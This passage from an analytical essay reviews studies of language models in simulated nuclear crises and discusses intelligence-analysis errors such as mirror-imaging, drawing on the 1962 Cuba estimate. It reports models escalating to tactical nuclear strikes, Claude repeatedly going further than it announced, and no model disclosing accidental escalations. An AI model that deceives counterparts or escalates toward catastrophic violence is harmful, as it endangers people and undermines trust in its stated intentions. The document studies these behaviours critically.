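GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much. Payne considers the models generally accurate, but his scale makes their accuracy hard to judge. All of conventional war falls within the first 100 points, while the single step from a tactical nuclear strike to a nuclear attack on a homeland base covers 125. A model that predicted limited sanctions (20) when its opponent launched a ground advance (70) would count as within 50 points. Payne also doesn't compare the models with a simple rule, such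 as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move, although the hide-and-seek experiment shows that a model can look capable and still lose to a rule like that.

Some models also faced opponents that were easier to predict. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. About 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts must have come from that game, and they were probably among the easiest.

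Claude's record of doing what it announced could mislead its opponents. At low levels of escalation, it did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500 points, it went further than announced in 70 per cent of its moves, and above 500 points it did so in 60 per cent. The other models had this information in their lists, but Payne found that they did not adjust to it.

### When a deadline changed the opponent

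Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other two models, and Claude won all six of its games. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six out of eight and Claude won two out of six. GPT-5.2's highest move in each game had a median of 175 points without a deadline and 900 with one.

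In the race for minerals, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything, and GPT-5.2 was behind when that turn began. Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it announced for five turns in a row, and predicted another conventional offensive. But GPT-5.2 had written that there was no later turn in which to recover, and that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

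Claude had been given the same deadline and winner-takes-all rule, so it had enough information to see that its opponent's position had changed. Its five turns of evidence were also weaker than they looked, because a rival that would never use nuclear weapons and one that would use them only as a last resort would both have fought conventionally up to that point. The likelihood ratio was close to 1, as it was for the German ships off Norway in 1940.

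Models sometimes identified a danger but left it out of their forecasts. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to outright victory. It wrote that desperation might override whatever was holding GPT-5.2 back from nuclear use, but predicted only a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won the game. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might conceal a real move towards a strategic strike, but forecast a lesser threat. GPT-5.2 went much further. A leader who received only the forecasts from such an adviser would not see the warnings.

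Payne cannot say how much of GPT-5.2's change came from the deadlines themselves, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, both sides were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) isolated the effect of a deadline in a much simpler game. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Four models played a total of 80 games without knowing how many rounds there would be, and 65 per cent of those games ended in an attack. They played another 80 knowing there would be exactly ten rounds, and all of those games ended in an attack.

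Game theory predicts this. In the last round, neither side has any future cooperation to lose, so attacking is the better move. Each side can foresee that, which gives it a reason to attack in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Chupilkin found this argument spelled out in the models' private notes, so a model can follow the logic when choosing its own moves. In Payne's games, the models often failed to apply it to their opponents.

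### Accidents and concessions

Payne's software also produced accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. Payne's prompts invited the models to consider revealing them, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote of Claude's "consistent escalation bias".

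Payne compares this to the human habit of explaining other people's conduct by their character and overlooking their circumstances, as the American and German governments did over Samoa. Claude deliberately went further than it had announced far more often than accidents happened, so an opponent that assumed intent would usually have been right. The models' mistake was not allowing for accidents. A leader who reasoned this way in October 1962 would have wrongly concluded that Khrushchev had ordered the U-2 shot down.

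Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model ever chose one, even when losing badly. The most accommodating move the models made was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, about 7 per cent of their moves. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have made surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models regarded any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

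The rules of the game are another possible reason. The side that escalated further gained territory, so conceding almost always meant losing some. The scenarios also warned against giving way. In the alliance test, for example, looking weak would set off a "cascade of defections" among partners. None of the 30 available actions was a trade of concessions, so a model could not end a crisis by making one, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did.

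### What the 95 per cent refers to

The most widely quoted figure from Payne's study is that 95 per cent of the games involved nuclear weapons in some way, but accounts differ on what the models did with them. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. Panda and Reddie, in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), give the same figure both for tactical use and for nuclear signalling by at least one side.

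Payne uses 95 per cent, or 20 of the 21 games, for two different things. In one passage it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and warnings. At least one side did so in every game. In a later passage it is the share with "tactical nuclear use", by which he means any action that scored 450 or more.

Two of the actions that scored 450 or more, at 850 and 950 points, were threats to launch a strategic attack rather than nuclear strikes. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat although nobody had used a nuclear weapon. Some actions may also have passed 450 by accident, since two of the three all-out nuclear wars came about that way. The study therefore shows that in 20 games at least one side reached 450 points or more, and in most of these somebody used a nuclear weapon. The exception was GPT-5.2's long game against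 itself.

A single move was enough to put a game in this group. On average, the models' moves scored 200 or less. The figure also does not estimate how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a leader who asked for advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put single questions about escalation to eight models, some newer than Payne's. Nuclear threats or nuclear use made up between 8 and 23 per cent of each model's answers.

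### Two experiments from 2024

Earlier experiments used models that are now long out of date, but they established the two main ways to test models in simulated crises: watching them play one another and comparing them with people.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model run eight invented countries over 14 simulated days in each game. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a second model then described the consequences. The researchers scored peaceful steps at −2 and nuclear attacks at 60. They ran ten games for each of five models in each of three scenarios.

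All five models escalated at the start, even in the scenario that began without a conflict, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. GPT-3.5 escalated most in that scenario, with its average escalation score rising from about 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in roughly 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them. In some games the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps. They did not ask the models for forecasts, so the experiment cannot show whether the countries misread each other or understood each other and fought anyway.

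Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts for *Human vs. Machine* and divided them into 48 teams to advise an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. Halfway through, a new AI-guided weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. To test how well a model can predict people, the experiment also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of this kind facing the same choices.

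GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were not better at imitating the experts. Both the models and the experts changed their responses depending on whether China was trying to escalate or to preserve the status quo. But after a restrained first move, the experts turned aggressive in the second move 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the models. With so few teams, the gap between the experts and GPT-4 could be due to chance.

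The researchers also told the models in some runs that every member of a team was a "strict pacifist", and in others that every member was an "aggressive sociopath". These descriptions made no statistically significant difference to the teams' choices. The same may be true of a system that imitates a foreign leader from a written profile, as the CIA's chatbot may do. Even a carefully researched paragraph about a president's caution may not change the system's decisions. The simulated discussions were also unrealistic, as the players mostly made short statements and agreed with one another.

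Payne noticed something similar with much newer models. Each model played the cautious president in some games and the unpredictable premier in others, and he reports that its style persisted in both roles. The profiles did affect what the models wrote. Gemini, for instance, referred to its reputation "as Premier Beta". But an analyst using Gemini to predict how the premier would act might have learned more about Gemini's own style than about the premier.

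### Why the models escalate

Researchers disagree about why the models escalate in simulated crises, and the cause affects how far anyone should trust a model to play an adversary. If the models are generally prone to aggression, they will make any adversary look more dangerous than it is. If the rules of the games produce the aggression, it may disappear when an analyst asks an open-ended question.

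Panda and Reddie blame the texts that models learn from. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written on how to end a nuclear crisis or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. The doubts officials express in private seldom reach the training data. Rivera and colleagues had already suggested that the literature's focus on escalation might be the cause, but neither group tested the idea.

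One of Rivera and colleagues' own results does fit it. Besides the finished GPT-4, they tested GPT-4-Base, which had gone through only the first stage of training, learning to predict text. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear attacks, and it once produced the justification "We have it! Let's use it." The two models are hard to compare, however, because an unfinished model follows instructions less reliably, and the researchers had to leave past actions out of GPT-4-Base's prompts to keep them short enough.

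Training texts cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 had learned from the same texts when it stayed at peace for 40 turns playing against itself and when it launched nuclear strikes as a deadline approached. Payne suspects that later training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate without ruling escalation out, so that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome its reluctance. He cannot test this from outside OpenAI. Panda and Reddie describe him as arguing nearly the reverse, that this training makes models more inclined to escalate.

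League and Dawson came to suspect that the rules of their games influenced whether the AI players escalated. In the first version, the players represented two nuclear powers with an old border dispute and set their own aims. League and Dawson had expected escalation, but the players avoided war, though they did carry out nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, one side, Red, also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided both war and demonstrations. In the third, the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

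League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also make any move, whereas Payne's had to choose from a menu. League and Dawson do not know which difference explains why their results were so much calmer than his. To find out, they propose running a few hundred games with a single version of one model and one scenario, varying only the objectives and the menu. RUSI, a British defence think tank, also gives a calmer account of AI simulations in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining, and any nuclear use was usually limited.

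Chupilkin's simple game supports the view that rules matter. The payoffs made a successful surprise attack the best result for either side, and 65 per cent of games ended in war. That share fell to 42.5 per cent when he let the players exchange non-binding public messages. When he added a third player, it rose to 81 per cent. But he also found large differences between models under identical rules, as Payne did. The evidence so far suggests that objectives and rules strongly affect how far models escalate, and that models differ in how readily they respond to them.

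This is only partly reassuring, because leaders in a crisis do have objectives and may well ask an adviser how to settle a dispute on their own terms. The problem is worse when a model plays the adversary. An analyst who writes in the prompt that the rival is determined to win has already assumed the rival's intent, so the model's aggressive reply is not evidence of it. American estimates of Soviet intentions were sometimes circular in the same way.

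Users can also reduce escalation with simple changes. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B. They first lowered its temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, from 1 to almost 0. This cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Adding a short summary of research on escalation to the prompt changed the score by only 8 per cent.

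Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that much of the escalation in these games is easy to change, but not that the calmer model understood its opponents any better. The same model ran all eight countries with the same calming instruction, which a real adversary would not receive. The researchers also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model, and its rivals took advantage of it every time. An adviser told to look for de-escalation could help a leader in a spiral but harm him against an aggressor, and the leader would still have to know which he was facing.

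### From model opponents to human ones

Even a perfect score in Payne's games would show only that a model could predict other models. Panda and Reddie argue that games without people provide data on language models and not on the human behaviour that drives real crises. League and Dawson accept this but think the games are still worth playing, because people and AI systems will increasingly make strategic decisions together. They also warn that repetition does not remove a model's bias. A thousand games with one model measure that model very precisely, including any tendency to exaggerate hostility.

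Payne's models also had better information than a leader would. They received an accurate list of what the opponent had announced and done, with no planted false reports and no doubt about whether a brigade had moved, and they had to predict one of 30 known actions. Because they had the relevant facts, their failures under deadlines are more worrying.

Real crises often differ from earlier ones, but a model may predict a repeat of past events. In some Napoleonic war games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. In a new crisis over Taiwan, a model that did the same might predict that a government will do what it did in 1996 or 2022, and present this as a judgement about the current crisis.

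In these games the models also made the decisions themselves. An AI adviser passes its forecast to a person, who may question it, ignore it or trust it too much, and games between models don't test which of these happens. In one exercise with human players, held by the National Security Institute at George Mason University in November 2025, defence attachés from NATO countries played through an Arctic crisis against a Russian team run by an AI system. The exercise aimed to test whether an off-the-shelf system could simulate a state credibly, according to the institute's report, *Playing the Adversary* (2026). The attachés could judge whether the AI's moves looked like Russia's, but nobody could check them against what the Russian government would have done.

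## Mirror-imaging and stereotyping

A leader who doesn't know how an adversary thinks may wrongly assume that it thinks as they do, an error called mirror-imaging. The opposite error is stereotyping, which means predicting an adversary's behaviour from a fixed picture of its nation or leader. An AI adviser could make either mistake, and instructions meant to prevent mirror-imaging may lead it to stereotype.

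### Mirror-imaging, rationality and ignorance

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book for CIA analysts, defines mirror-imaging as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in its place. In 1977 American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many officials, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they thought South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. In 1998 experts expected the fear of American sanctions to stop India's new government from testing nuclear weapons, but the government tested them anyway.

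Mirror-imaging is easy to confuse with assuming that an adversary is rational. Take a leader who is deciding whether to put missiles secretly on an ally's island. If he is rational, he will go ahead when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

where p is the chance, as he sees it, that his opponent will let the missiles stay, G is what he gains if they stay, and L is what he loses if he has to remove them. An analyst who assumes only that he is rational assumes that he follows this rule. She still has to find out p, G and L, and all three are in his head. She is mirror-imaging if she fills in the numbers her own government would use.

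Suppose G and L are equal, so the leader should go ahead if he puts p above 50 per cent. The analyst's government would put p at 20 per cent, so she predicts that he will hold back. But if he puts p at 70 per cent, he will send the missiles, and his reasoning will be as sound as hers.

Simple ignorance is also different, because an analyst who doesn't know the three numbers can say so. Heuer accepts that mirror-imaging may be the only option when nobody can find out what another country is thinking, but he warns analysts never to put much confidence in the result. Mirror-imaging does damage when analysts present the guess as knowledge of the adversary.

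The assumption of rationality can also fail by itself. Like Jervis, Heuer warns in *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect*, a chapter of the same book, that other governments look more coordinated than they are. If ministries are pursuing different goals, the government may have no single set of numbers to discover.

### The estimate of September 1962

In 1962 Soviet deliveries of military supplies to Cuba rose steeply, and American intelligence agencies had to judge where the build-up was heading. They gave their assessment on 19 September in CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), better known as SNIE 85-3-62. The analysts thought the Soviet Union was supplying air and coastal defences and threatening to retaliate mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They wrote that Soviet leaders "evidently" recognised that an offensive base might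 provoke the invasion they wanted to prevent.

The analysts did consider nuclear missiles. They wrote that medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, although they thought a submarine base more likely. They reasoned that either step would break with Soviet practice and show that Moscow was far more willing to take risks than it had been so far. They therefore judged a missile deployment unlikely, but a U-2 photographed the missile sites 25 days later.

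This was a subtler failure than Acheson's in 1950. Acheson could not see that China might feel threatened, whereas the analysts of 1962 put the Soviet and Cuban fear of an American attack in their first paragraph. But they wrote "evidently" when they had no evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed the risk of a base. An earlier estimate had also described the Soviet view without evidence of it. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes its judgement that the value of such bases "in Soviet eyes" would probably not outweigh the risks, and the Hoover Institution points out that this estimate looked twenty years ahead.

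### Kent's defence

Sherman Kent, who headed the board that produced the September estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), an article that was secret at the time. He argued that his analysts had not ignored evidence, because there was hardly any. Human observers had sent in more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months before the photographs, but the CIA's inspector general later found only eight that might relate to strategic missiles. Kent thought two or three of these deserved serious attention, and none had arrived by 19 September.

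So the analysts relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier Cold War crises, and Moscow must have known that Americans were furious about Castro. When the analysts asked whether the Soviet Union would take so great a risk in Cuba, Kent wrote, the pattern of Soviet foreign policy "shouted out its negative".

Kent argued mainly that Khrushchev had made the mistake. The analysts went wrong, he wrote, "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". They had judged correctly that the United States would not tolerate the missiles, and Khrushchev showed that he had misjudged the American response when he withdrew them. Kent thought this partly vindicated the estimate.

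In terms of the rule above, Kent's analysts had the right value for p, but their job was to predict what Khrushchev would do, and he acted on his own, wrong value. Kent wrote that an analyst normally assumes a foreign leader is sane, has to discuss the decision with others, knows his country's interests and traditions, and is well informed. The last of these turns an assumption of rationality into mirror-imaging, because "well informed" here meant sharing Washington's view of the American mood. Kent came close to saying so himself at the end of the article, where he wondered whether the Kremlin trusted stolen documents more than its own ambassador's reports.

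Smith (2007) replied to Kent in *The Perils of Analysis*, published in the CIA's journal. Nothing in Kent's account suggested that anyone had tested the assumption that Moscow understood American anger. Khrushchev had also calculated that the United States would not dare to act against the missiles once they were operational. Smith wrote that the analysts, despite their expertise, had imagined "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor".

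Garthoff, a historian of the crisis, instead attributes the main error to a lack of "estimative empathy", by which he means that American intelligence underrated the strength and importance of the Soviet wish to defend and deter. That is a mistake about G. If Khrushchev stood to gain four times as much from keeping Castro in power as he would lose from a failed attempt, he should have gone ahead at any p above 20 per cent, and he would not have needed to misjudge the Americans very badly. Kent conceded part of this. His analysts had recognised that the Soviet Union wanted to deter an invasion, but had not asked whether it might see long-range missiles as a stronger deterrent.

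Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba may not have been a mistake. He lost the missiles and came close to a war he did not want, but he also obtained a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba. The September estimate had named the danger of such an invasion as his main concern. Kent's article does not mention the promise. Even if Khrushchev did blunder, an estimate of intent has to allow for an adversary's blunders, because leaders have to prepare for those too.

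In Kent's defense, one surprise does not prove that the analysts gave the wrong odds. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, had told officials on 10 August that he believed the Soviet Union would take the risk. He was right, but Smith notes that some of those present found his arguments unconvincing. The better criticism is that the analysts' conclusion depended on what Moscow understood, which they had only assumed.

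Such assumptions are hard to change even when contrary evidence arrives. Heuer describes Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, in which a general belief about what the adversary wanted always prevailed over reports of preparations that contradicted it. In 1973, for example, Israel believed that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough air power to control the skies.

### How a language model could make the same mistake

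A language model's makers, training texts and users come from particular countries. English is the most common language on the public web. A model that has learned about Russian motives mostly from English texts will have learned a lot about how Americans and Britons see those motives. Adding Russian texts would help, but only to a limited extent, because the Russian government does not publish its private deliberations.

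The language a model reasons in affects its answers. Jensen and colleagues report that Touchent (2026) found some models far less willing to recommend a nuclear strike when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. This could be because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is different, or because the models reason differently in a language they were trained on less. Either way, the Japanese answer would not necessarily be closer to what a Japanese government would decide. But an analyst who asks only in English would not find out that the answer depends on the language.

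Training a model to give answers that people approve of could make mirror-imaging worse. A rater cannot check a prediction about the Kremlin against the Kremlin's plans, so she can judge only whether it sounds sensible, and she is likely to do so by her own standards. In September 1962, Kent's board would probably have given a low mark to a prediction that Khrushchev would secretly ship nuclear missiles to Cuba. Nobody has shown how large this effect is in current models.

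A prompt can include the user's assumptions about what the adversary fears, just as it can include an assumption of hostile intent. The model may then add pages of plausible detail about the adversary's history and politics, all organized around the fears the user listed.

Some mirror-imaging may also come from the model's own habits. For example, GPT-5.2, the most restrained player in Payne's games without a deadline, underestimated how aggressive its rivals would be.

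### An AI plays Russia against NATO

The National Security Institute's exercise of November 2025 shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. Fifteen defence attachés and other senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries played the alliance. An off-the-shelf OpenAI model, which the institute calls "ChatGPT 4.0" and which was already old at the time, played Russia. The simulated crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard with a Northern Fleet escort.

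The institute prompted the model to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its ministries and security services, and the risk of escalation, and then produce one national decision per turn. The prompt also included a scoring formula with a penalty for escalation. The penalty was the average of three risks: retaliation by NATO, disapproval from China and instability at home.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage portraying the boarding as aggression and ordered deniable underwater operations. The attachés disagreed about whether to keep pushing or hold back. They recognised the mixture of legal pretexts, economic pressure and deniable action as Russian.

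Four outside experts on Russia also reviewed the game. They found the AI too orderly. It never made a direct nuclear threat, never sent the kind of personal provocation associated with Vladimir Putin and never reacted out of proportion. One expert called it logical and measured, and said these words do not always fit the Kremlin. Another thought Russia treats escalation as a repeated game of chicken, but the AI showed little sign of this. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no visible Russian purpose.

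This looks like mirror-imaging, and the institute partly explains it that way. It suggests that language models tend to produce rationalised answers that a consensus would support, because they learned from a broad mass of written and theoretical text. But it also admits that the escalation penalty rewarded caution. A player that loses points for risking retaliation will avoid risking it, regardless of what it learned about Russia in training. The prompt also gave Putin's regime the greatest weight in decisions without describing how Putin behaves in a crisis.

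Payne's games are some evidence that the prompt was responsible for the model's behavior. Escalation gained territory in those games, and newer models used nuclear weapons in most of them. In the Arctic crisis, escalation lost points, and the model never even threatened a nuclear strike. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the models and scenarios were different. A better test would be to run the Arctic crisis again without the penalty, and then have the same model play Norway. If it played Norway as methodically as it played Russia, the style would come from the model itself.

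If the penalty was the cause, the exercise would still be an example of mirror-imaging, but the error would belong to the people who wrote the prompt rather than to the model. They decided how much Russia should fear NATO's retaliation, much as Kent's analysts had decided how much Moscow should fear Washington's.

### From national style to stereotype

The obvious remedy for mirror-imaging is to study how the adversary differs. In the 1950s, American officials feared a "nuclear Pearl Harbor", a long-range surprise attack. Soviet officials feared another Barbarossa, the German invasion of 1941, this time with nuclear weapons on the battlefield. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) traces these fears partly to geography, since the United States was a sea power used to fighting overseas and the Soviet Union was a land power. It borrows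 the term "national styles" for such differences. An American who knew about Barbarossa could understand why Soviet negotiators kept returning to dangers that seemed secondary in Washington.

Knowledge of this sort becomes a stereotype when evidence can no longer change the prediction. In Bayesian terms, a country's history may reasonably affect the prior odds. If Russia has often used deniable forces, an analyst should start with higher odds that the armed men at a border post are Russian. He goes wrong if he then treats every later report as equally likely whether he is right or wrong, interpreting restraint as cunning and taking aggression at face value. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, and the posterior odds never move from the prior.

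The September 1962 estimate also contains some of this error. The analysts saw the Soviet leadership as cautious and judged its next moves on that basis. They were mirror-imaging when they assumed that Moscow saw the risks as Washington did, and their view of the Soviets as cautious made that assumption look like expert knowledge.

### Changing the name of the country

Changing the country's name while keeping the crisis the same can show whether a language model relies on national stereotypes. Jensen and colleagues did this in a benchmark of 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios for unnamed states. The researchers then inserted the names of real states and asked eight models what the state should do. They gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random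 order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the acting state was one of nine countries with nuclear weapons. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Seven of the eight models did so most often for North Korea. The eighth, Claude, did so more often for France and Pakistan. When the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response, a model's rate changed by at most 8 percentage points, so the name of the state mattered more.

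Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, and they have good reasons. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so advice to Pakistan perhaps ought to differ from advice to India. Among the answers the researchers read closely, a quarter of those for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The results also do not simply divide Western states from the rest, since France's were close to Russia's and China's were just below Britain's.

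The models were also advising the named state, which is a different task from predicting its actions. But an analyst who wanted a model to imitate North Korea would write a very similar prompt, and the answer might well depend more on the country's name than on the circumstances of the crisis.

A test could separate the effect of doctrine from that of reputation by giving an invented country North Korea's arsenal and stated policy. If the rate stayed near 31 per cent, the policy would explain most of it, but a fall to the American level would mean that North Korea's name explained most of it.

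A single answer would be of little use in such a test. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and DeepSeek did so on 42 per cent. An analyst who asked once about North Korea and once about the United States could easily mistake random variation for a difference between the countries, or miss a real difference.

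Other research suggests that models also treat states differently outside nuclear policy. In CSIS's earlier benchmark, on critical foreign policy decisions, recommendations varied widely between models and depended on which state was acting. Choi and colleagues (2026) built a test from UN Security Council records and found that models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. If an AI adviser is biased against Russia, more knowledge of Russian history may simply make it better at justifying that bias.

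### When an imitation becomes a caricature

A caricature exaggerates whatever makes a person or group distinctive. Written profiles encourage caricature because their limited space usually goes to a leader's grievances and taste for risk, rather than to the fact that he is often tired, busy and keen to put off decisions. A model that draws on such a profile for every answer may then simulate a leader who talks only about his grievances and the risks he wants to take.

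People do this without computers too. Kent recalled an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff of former Communists. They soon produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" to Soviet problems, which he thought Stalin or Khrushchev would have dismissed. Former Communists might understand how Communists think without knowing how the few men who ran Soviet policy thought.

The evidence that language models also caricature adversaries in a crisis is thin. In the Arctic game, the AI playing Russia repeatedly combined diplomatic, military, economic and media moves, much as a Western article on hybrid warfare would describe. Participants noticed that it sometimes seemed to apply pressure regardless of what NATO had done. The experts found none of the bottlenecks, corruption and distorted reports that hamper real Russian operations. Yet it was too calm to be a caricature of Putin. In Lamparth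 and colleagues' 2024 experiment, older models barely changed their choices when told that every player was a pacifist or a sociopath, which is the opposite of caricature.

A model may therefore portray an adversary's manner correctly but its decisions incorrectly, as Gemini perhaps did when it played the premier in Payne's games. This error would be harder to notice than a crude stereotype, because readers can check only the manner.

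### Whether curing one error causes the other

The National Security Institute proposes to make its next AI adversary more realistic by describing the adversary's strategic culture in the prompt. It suggests modelling sensitivity to humiliation and status, as well as the leader's taste for brinkmanship. For example, the AI's tolerance for risk might jump after a perceived humiliation and drop after NATO committed forces decisively.

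Such an AI would no longer behave like a cautious committee, but it would lash out when humiliated because somebody had told it to. Experts who believe that Russia behaves this way would find it convincing, and a leader who watched the game might conclude that the AI had confirmed their theory. The instruction about decisive force is the more dangerous of the two because it tells the AI to act as the deterrence model predicts. If Russia's leaders were in fact afraid, a large deployment might provoke them instead of deterring them, and the leader would not have seen that danger in the simulation.

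The same trade-off existed in 1962. An analyst who assumed the Kremlin was reckless rather than cautious would have correctly predicted the missiles in Cuba, but would have had more trouble predicting that Khrushchev would remove them. Kent also warned against assuming that the adversary will do the worst he can. Leaders who hear worst-case predictions often enough either stop listening or get scared and make bad decisions.

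Analysts can correct mirror-imaging without resorting to a stereotype, however. Questioning one assumption affects only the predictions that depend on it, whereas replacing the whole adversary with a national character affects every prediction. Smith thinks that a check of assumptions in 1962 would have raised the question of how well Moscow understood American feeling about Castro, and might have led Washington to tell the Soviet government about that feeling explicitly. Smith doubts that the check would have changed many minds about Khrushchev, but it could have persuaded the analysts to state their assumption openly.

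An analyst can ask a language model how Khrushchev believes the Americans will react, and what evidence supports that. This at least produces a claim that somebody can investigate, whereas asking "What would Khrushchev do?" invites an impersonation.

### Checking without the adversary's records

Events provide only a weak check. Heuer observes that even when analysts learn that their prediction came true, they seldom know whether it did so for the reasons they gave.

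Archives provide better evidence, but they open several decades too late. Heitchue (2022) could compare American intelligence in 1962 with Soviet actions in Cuba only because of later Russian disclosures. According to Garthoff, even during the crisis American intelligence failed to discover that the island held a significant Soviet force with tactical nuclear weapons. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes the Russian archives as having opened "a bit", with new information still emerging slowly.

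Today's models can't be fairly tested on old crises, because their training data includes accounts of how those crises ended. A fair test on the Cuban missile crisis would need a model trained only on texts from before September 1962.

Panels of experts are quicker, and the Arctic exercise depended on them. They can catch plain errors. The Latvian attaché, for instance, noticed that the AI had justified a safety zone by citing a maritime convention that doesn't provide for one. They are a weaker check on judgments of intent, since American experts on the Soviet Union helped write the September estimate.

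Consistency tests have a different limit, which is that a model can be consistent and still be quick to escalate. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, with all five runs agreeing on 72 per cent of prompts, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other model. Tests that swap country names can mislead too, because a model that gives the same answer for every country may be free of stereotypes, or it may be assuming that every government thinks like the one its developers know best.

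A government can test a model against its own secret records. American officials could give the model only foreign reporting about the United States, have it predict what a past president would do in a crisis that never became public, and compare the answer with the files. This would not show how well the model understands Moscow, but if it caricatured the White House based on a short profile, officials would have good reason to distrust its portrayal of the Kremlin.

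## Reading hostility into ambiguous acts

In September 1962 American analysts missed a real threat. A warning system can make the opposite mistake and report preparations for an attack that nobody is planning. Most of what a state does before an attack also happens at other times. Armies hold exercises, hospitals collect blood and officials work late. A system that counts such acts as evidence without accounting for how common they are in peacetime will find more evidence the harder it looks. The Soviet Union built a system like this in the early 1980s, and historians still argue about how dangerous it was.

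### The KGB's computer model

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the fullest American account, stayed secret until 2015. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the White House, wrote it after reading hundreds of documents and holding more than 75 interviews with American and British officials.

According to the board, the KGB began using a computer model in 1979 to compare Soviet and American power. It had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could not judge the balance without one. The model held 40,000 weighted items of data, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures, and the Politburo is said to have received monthly reports.

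The United States had a fixed score of 100 in the model. KGB experts believed the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, and preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. One passage, whose source is redacted, mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the board found no military plan tied to the model and could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo.

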